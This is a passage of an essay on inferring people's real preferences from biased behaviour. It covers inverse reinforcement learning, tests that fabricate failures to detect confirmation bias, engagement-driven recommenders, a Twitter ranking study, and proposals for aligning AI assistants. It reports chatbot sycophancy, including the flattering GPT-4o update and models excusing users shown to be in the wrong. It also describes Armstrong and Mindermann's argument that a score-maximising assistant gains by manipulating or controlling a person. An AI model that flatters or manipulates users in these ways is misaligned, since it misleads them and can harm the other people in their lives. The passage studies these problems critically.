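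Later work examines what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred goal becomes faulty. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three standard models tolerates even a slight error about how much a person discounts the future. Such an error is hard to avoid because economists' estimates of discounting vary widely.

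A bias can also make a person's goals easier to infer if the observer knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of someone near a dangerous hole with rewards on either side. A rational person walks away whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show which one that is, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

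Researchers have since applied similar ideas to people who are still learning what they like, as in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), and to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) weights each rating separately, so that a rater who avoids a common bias doesn't lose influence just because the question tends to provoke that bias.

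### When the system can interfere

If observation isn't enough, a system might change something and see how the person reacts. Biechy, Li and colleagues (*From Observation to Intervention*, 2026) prove what this can achieve for an idealised user who chooses repeatedly among a few options. Each choice turns out well or badly, and she learns correctly from what she thinks happened. To choose, she draws a success rate for each option at random from those she considers plausible, then takes the option with the highest draw. The system records her choices but not how they turned out.

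The proof about passive observation assumes a static bias: the user perceives a good outcome as good with a fixed probability u, and a bad outcome as good with a fixed probability v, whatever she expected. Suppose lunch is good 60 per cent of the time at one café near Lena's work and 20 per cent of the time at another, and that u is 0.9 and v is 0.3. Lunch then seems good to her 66 per cent of the time at the first café (0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 40) and 42 per cent at the second. An unbiased woman whose cafés really are good 66 and 42 per cent of the time would be exactly as likely to produce the same pattern of visits. No method that uses only the visits can do better than chance at telling the two women apart, however long the record.

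Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what the person already believes. The surer Lena is that a café is good, the more likely she is to remember a bad lunch there as a good one. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain starting beliefs, a user with this bias may keep choosing a worse option for ever. They leave open whether passive observation could detect the bias.

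The system can detect this bias by making one option fail repeatedly and checking whether the user still chooses it. Suppose she initially expects the option to succeed 83 per cent of the time, as if she had seen five successes and one failure. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects success 23 per cent of the time and will probably choose something else. A user who has registered every failure as a success expects it 95 per cent of the time and keeps choosing the same option. By the theorem, for any error rate above zero, some finite number of failures is enough to tell the two kinds of user apart.

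This requires a user who recognises every success, becomes rapidly less likely to notice failures as her confidence grows, and is already confident in the option when the test begins. The main theorem also assumes that the system dictates her choices during the test, though a second result covers users who choose freely. If the bias is static, the test can fail completely. For example, if Lena overlooks some good lunches but never mistakes a bad one for a good one, she registers forced failures exactly as an unbiased user would.

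The simulations match the proofs, as expected, because the simulated users obey the same equations. Statistical classifiers that were given only choices were right 50 per cent of the time. With forced failures, the two kinds of user could be told apart with 90 per cent accuracy after 16 rounds if the system dictated their choices and after 27 if it did not. The theorem guaranteed this only after 260 rounds. An unbiased user suffered about 16 forced failures when the system dictated choices and about 10 when it did not.

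Biechy and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B. When it saw only users' choices, it did no better than chance at telling which users were biased. When it also saw the record of forced failures, its yes-or-no verdicts were right at most 68 per cent of the time. Its confidence scores, however, ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92 per cent of the time, so much of the information in the scores was lost in the verdicts. In another test the model played the user. After a failure, it reported a success up to 35 per cent of the time if its track record had led it to expect one.

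No human users took part, and people may persist for reasons the model leaves out. A woman who returns to a café after 16 bad lunches may be fond of the owner or suspect that someone is tricking her. Biechy and colleagues mention habits, changing goals and strategic behaviour among the other possible explanations.

### What each method takes for granted

All these methods get past the impossibility result by assuming something about the person, and economists who correct preferences make similar assumptions.

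| Method | Key assumption | Similar assumption in economics |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The person's errors take a known form, such as hyperbolic discounting | Prospect theory describes the errors in patients' survey answers |
| Shah and colleagues, with some known goals | The researchers know what the person wants in some tasks | Everyone wants to pay less for identical electricity |
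| Shah and colleagues, without known goals | The person is close to rational | Most choices show what people prefer |
| Biechy and colleagues | Forced failures change choices only through what the user believes about the option | Information about light bulbs changes choices only by correcting mistakes |

Some economists have described the problem in similar terms. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes Bernheim and Taubinsky's warning that many models of how people choose can account for the same choices. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proves that choices from sets of two and three options are enough to identify a person's preferences uniquely. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes a specific model of how two mental systems interact, which restricts the planner in advance.

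Bernheim and Rangel's ranking needs no model of error when a person's choices are consistent. It still rules out the possibility that Oscar dislikes cake and always chooses badly, but only by assuming that whatever he always chooses is better for him. An AI system could adopt the same rule and ask him what he wants when his choices conflict, but it would then never correct someone who makes the same mistake every time.

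### Consent to an experiment on one's preferences

An assistant that can influence people has a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if it aims only to maximise its estimate of how well a person's goal is met, it can score higher by taking control of him whenever he is less than fully rational. It can even score higher by changing his behaviour to suit a goal he probably doesn't have. Suppose leaving a man alone scores 60. Getting him hooked on a simple game lowers the score on his likely goal to 50, but there is a 2 per cent chance that he really wants the game, which would score 1,000. The expected score is 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 1,000, or 69. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". The requirement to get his consent has to be a separate rule, because an assistant that only maximises its estimate may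 score higher by ignoring it.

Biechy and colleagues accept that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive in real use, and write that "fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited". They would allow only low-stakes tests that users have agreed to, with evidence that users can check. This rules out the most direct use of their theorem. A system could instead show Lena her actual lunch ratings and see whether she changes her mind, but the theorem doesn't show how well that would work.

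If a system told Lena which failures were artificial, she would rightly ignore them and the test would show nothing. Medical trials handle a similar problem by asking people to agree in advance not to be told which treatment they are getting. A practice game could work the same way if players knew that some results would be altered, could stop at any time and learned afterwards which results were real. That would be reasonable for points in a game but not for health advice, where someone might act on a false result before learning the truth.

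Lena can agree to the test without agreeing to what the system does with the result. If the system concludes that she is biased, she should be able to see and dispute that conclusion, because she may be the only one who knows that she goes to the café for the company.

A more open method is to ask people for the missing information. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations aimed at what the first ones left unclear. The person knows what the robot is asking for and can refuse. The method still assumes that her goal is the same in both sets of demonstrations and that only her attention changes. If the request changes what she cares about, as a poster about heart disease might at lunchtime, the robot will combine two goals into one.

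## Recommenders and assistants that act on corrected preferences

A robot can ask for another demonstration when it needs one, but a video site picks a new clip every few seconds, too often to ask each time, so it relies mostly on what people click and how long they watch. The industry calls this engagement, and ranking clips by engagement uses revealed preference on a very large scale.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps and must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. They assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy, to show that misreading behaviour does harm even when nobody is seeking advertising revenue.

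### Staying longer than one wants to

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Suppose Maya opens a video app. Each clip is worth v to her considered side, and watching it costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise do with the time. After each clip there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to her. But there is also a probability p that a clip grips her impulsive side, and then she watches the next one whether she wants to or not. On average she watches 1/(1 − q) clips that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't, so

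average visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Her considered preferences determine whether she opens the app, and she stays away if the net benefit would be negative. In this example, v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the app | q | p | Clips per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Clips that hold her interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
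| Clips that are harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Clips that are harder still to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tested the second and third versions against the original would see the same improvement, from five clips to nine, even though one version nearly doubles what Maya gets out of the app and the other wipes out most of it. If the platform kept making clips harder to stop watching, her visits would lengthen to ten clips, where she would gain nothing, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

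More gripping clips can sometimes benefit Maya. Suppose livelier editing raises p and adds 1.25p to the value of each clip. Her benefit then rises from 5 to 7.25 as p goes from 0 to 0.6, and falls after that, while her visits keep getting longer. Break reminders help some users and leave others slightly worse off. If the app replaces one clip in ten with a reminder that has no value, no grip and no effect on her appetite, her benefit from the hard-to-stop version rises from 1 to about 1.9, but her benefit from the original falls from 5 to about 4.4.

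To find out which version of the recommender it is running, a platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If Maya says she wanted to watch five clips and her record shows nine, the gap measures how much longer the app kept her than she wanted. Closing the gap is a poor goal in itself, because someone who never opens the app also never stays longer than they wanted.

This analysis assumes that the considered side's view is Maya's real preference, as Kleinberg and colleagues openly acknowledge. Bernheim and Rangel declined to make that assumption about temptation, and Maya might reasonably think, after a bad day, that the seventh clip was worth it. The model gives good reason to distrust engagement, but no separate reason to trust what she says in a survey the next morning.

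### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of the gap between the tweets that Twitter, now X, selected for people and the tweets they said they wanted. Twitter was ranking tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants went through the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

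Twitter's ranking picked angrier tweets than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary), and tweets more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted the tweets it picked slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06, which suggests that engagement was a tolerable guide to most content. But they wanted the ranking's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

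Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's ranking. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets attacking her own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

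This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection makes people fairer. Milli and her co-authors contrast it with a study of Facebook, where ranking by users' stated preferences showed them less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. A preference for one's own political side seems to survive reflection better, and if so, correcting for impulse won't remove it. A designer who wants to remove it needs another justification, and one candidate is Goodin's argument for excluding hostile preferences. The researchers tried something similar when they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents. This greatly reduced the hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side, and it didn't override readers' stated preferences because it only affected tweets they had scored equally.

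The third feed was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets. Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of them, so there may have been few courteous tweets from the other side to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets is tedious. People may also say they want what they think they ought to want.

### Chatbots that flatter

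Companies can misjudge what users want even when they ask them directly instead of inferring it from engagement. In April 2025, user feedback misled OpenAI, which released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers train the model by having it write replies, scoring them on several measures and making high-scoring replies more likely. An update to the model added a new measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the company's standard tests looked good and a small group of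 users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It now promises to block a release over such doubts even when the user tests look good.

That promise puts experts' judgement above users' ratings. OpenAI could defend it as deferring to what the same users would say later, and the software developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI looked at user feedback over the weekend before the withdrawal, but it published no figures showing that people who had liked the flattery changed their minds. Its first statement, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default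 can't capture every preference".

An experiment gives better evidence that the ratings are unreliable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models said on average that 51 per cent of them were not at fault.

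The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a quarrel and either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to flatter or not to. In these live conversations, people who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who got the other one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In both experiments people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

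Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings don't show which kind people would choose after comparing the two. Participants may have liked the flattery without recognising it. The forum's verdict could also be wrong, since strangers voted on one person's account of a quarrel.

There are two reasons to give those high ratings less weight. First, the user may be mistaken about how his conduct looks to an outsider. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider her point of view, so he was missing relevant information. Second, she is worse off if he doesn't apologise. This second reason doesn't depend on his corrected preferences, and it would still apply if he knew exactly what the chatbot was doing and enjoyed it.

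### What to aim at instead

Sunstein would still aim to satisfy people's preferences, but would correct them more skilfully. He has proposed AI advisers that help people choose products such as cars and fridges, making up for missing information and for biases such as neglecting running costs. This is his earlier position with a better-informed choice architect. An adviser that knows how far a buyer drives could partly answer Sugden's complaint that official fuel ratings leave out what the buyer knows. It would not help with someone like Mary, who prefers whichever insurance plan she starts with.

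In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued against using preferences as the target for AI assistants. They proposed that an assistant should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good accountant doesn't hide a loss to please a client, and on this view a chatbot shouldn't flatter users even if flattery raises its ratings. Sugden's contractarian approach also appeals to agreement, but it can lead to a different result. If a company is content to offer a flattering chatbot and a user is content to use it, Sugden's criterion counts a rule against flattery as a lost opportunity.

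Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of options doesn't include the reasons for it. Someone who puts her career before her friends has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or afraid of her father. Edelman and colleagues argue that economists' attempts to fix this, including laundered preferences, all rely on judgements that don't come from the preferences themselves, such as what counts as full information or which of Bernheim and Rangel's conditions are ancillary.

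Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about and why, and separate this from fads and cravings. For example, an assistant asked about health might work out that the user wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. Thoma similarly starts from desires in economics, and Sugden's reply that desires may shift as easily as choices applies here too. Edelman and colleagues want the models to recognise what most people would accept as legitimate values. This is also an outside standard, though they are open about it, and they say the approach is still mostly theoretical.

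In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the observation that a system that talks to someone every day changes what she wants. They would let the system pursue her well-being only within five limits.

- It shouldn't set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments.
- She should endorse what happened when she looks back.
- It may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
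- It mustn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Several of these limits have counterparts in economics. The limit on false beliefs covers factual error but not moral disagreement, much like Bernheim's test for Norma's choice of box. Keeping options open is close to Sugden's criterion, although he would apply it no matter how certain the system was. The limit based on looking back has the weakness that Sunstein found in "as judged by themselves", because a system could satisfy it by changing the person until she approved.

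The third limit should prevent this, but whether it does depends on what the recommender is compared with. Suppose a reader's taste for long articles, on a 100-point scale, would drop by 1 point a month with a plain feed and drops by 3 with a recommender. The gap is 2 points after one month and 10 after five, and the five monthly gaps add up to 30. If the designers allow a total of 25, the recommender breaks the limit in the fifth month. It would break the limit sooner if the comparison were a good school library, which might have raised her taste. Kanwal and Tran say that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone who is already addicted. They call the scheme a sketch and leave open how to measure its quantities.

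### Hiding an option to prevent a mistake

A system can also prevent mistakes by leaving out options, without a richer account of the person's values. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that picks a short list from which a person chooses. The person has a true ranking of the options but sometimes misreads it. For instance, a driver has three routes and likes the first best, but one time in ten she confuses it with the second. If the map shows only the first and third, she gets the best route every time.

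Unlike her, the map ranks the third route above the second, and she benefits from the difference. Song and colleagues prove that when only one item is worth anything to her, the ideal program puts that item first and lists all the others in reverse order. She then chooses between her favourite and things she would never mistake for it. This approach fails if the program demotes her favourite, and it can fail if she chooses very unreliably or if several options are nearly as good.

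Using one map for everyone causes problems. Suppose some drivers like the second route best and choose it nine times in ten.

| Drivers who like route 1 / route 2 best | Get their best route from the full list | Get it when the map hides route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 95 / 5 | 90 | 95 |
| 85 / 15 | 90 | 85 |

In the middle row the total improves, but the five drivers who prefer route 2 never get it. Song and colleagues found the same conflict when they designed three-item menus using data on how about 5,000 people ranked kinds of sushi. The menu with the highest total benefit usually helped fewer people than a menu copied from the most common ranking. Beyond a certain point, every menu helped a smaller share of people as they chose more reliably. The researchers had to simulate the mistakes because they couldn't tell mistakes from unusual tastes in the survey data.

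The economic counterpart is the choice architect who removed other people's impatient options in the experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels. The model also assumes that people have a settled preference ranking, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt.

### Three rules for a system that corrects people

The policy debate suggests some rules that a designer could adopt without first deciding what people really want. One is to override a choice only when it rests on a factual error. Under this rule, a map app could tell a driver who thinks a route is the quickest that another is ten minutes faster, but it could not hide the route from someone who likes the view. The rule would also let a chatbot point out what a user's story leaves out about the other person, without telling him that he behaved badly.

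The rule does little for Maya. If she has lost track of time, the app could tell her that she has been watching for an hour, but it couldn't stop after the fifth clip, because she knows what the clips are like. The rule also gives no guidance on what a system should do before anyone has made an error, although a feed needs some order and a chatbot needs some tone, just as the cafeteria had to put something first.

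Showing the correction gives the user a chance to reject it. In the route example, the map helps the confused driver only by hiding route 2. If it displayed "route 2 left out: ten minutes slower", she would see why the list was shorter, and a driver who wanted the view could object. The wording matters, because some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed their choices to fit even the absurd rules, so some users will probably accept a correction merely because it is suggested. A feed can't explain the position of every tweet, but it can show a note at the top saying that it ranks by what the user said she wanted, and let her change that.

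A third rule is to keep the original option available. Twitter's users could switch to the chronological feed, and a map with route 2 one tap away would serve the five drivers in the middle row of the table, as long as they knew it was there. This rule therefore depends on showing people the correction. The right to opt out of a pension was of little use to German employees who didn't know whether they were enrolled in one.

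When Maya is tempted, having an option one tap away may be the problem, since her impulsive side will tap. The recommender could let her decide how hard the next clip is to reach, as users of the screen-time app did when they set their own limits. If she can lift the limit after a day's delay, she keeps the option and loses only the instant access she chose to give up.

Flattery fits this rule least well. A user who wants only praise for his poem could switch that on without affecting anyone else. If he asks for the same treatment when he describes a quarrel with his sister, being misled could also lead him to harm her, and he can't accept that risk on her behalf even if he accepts the risk to himself.
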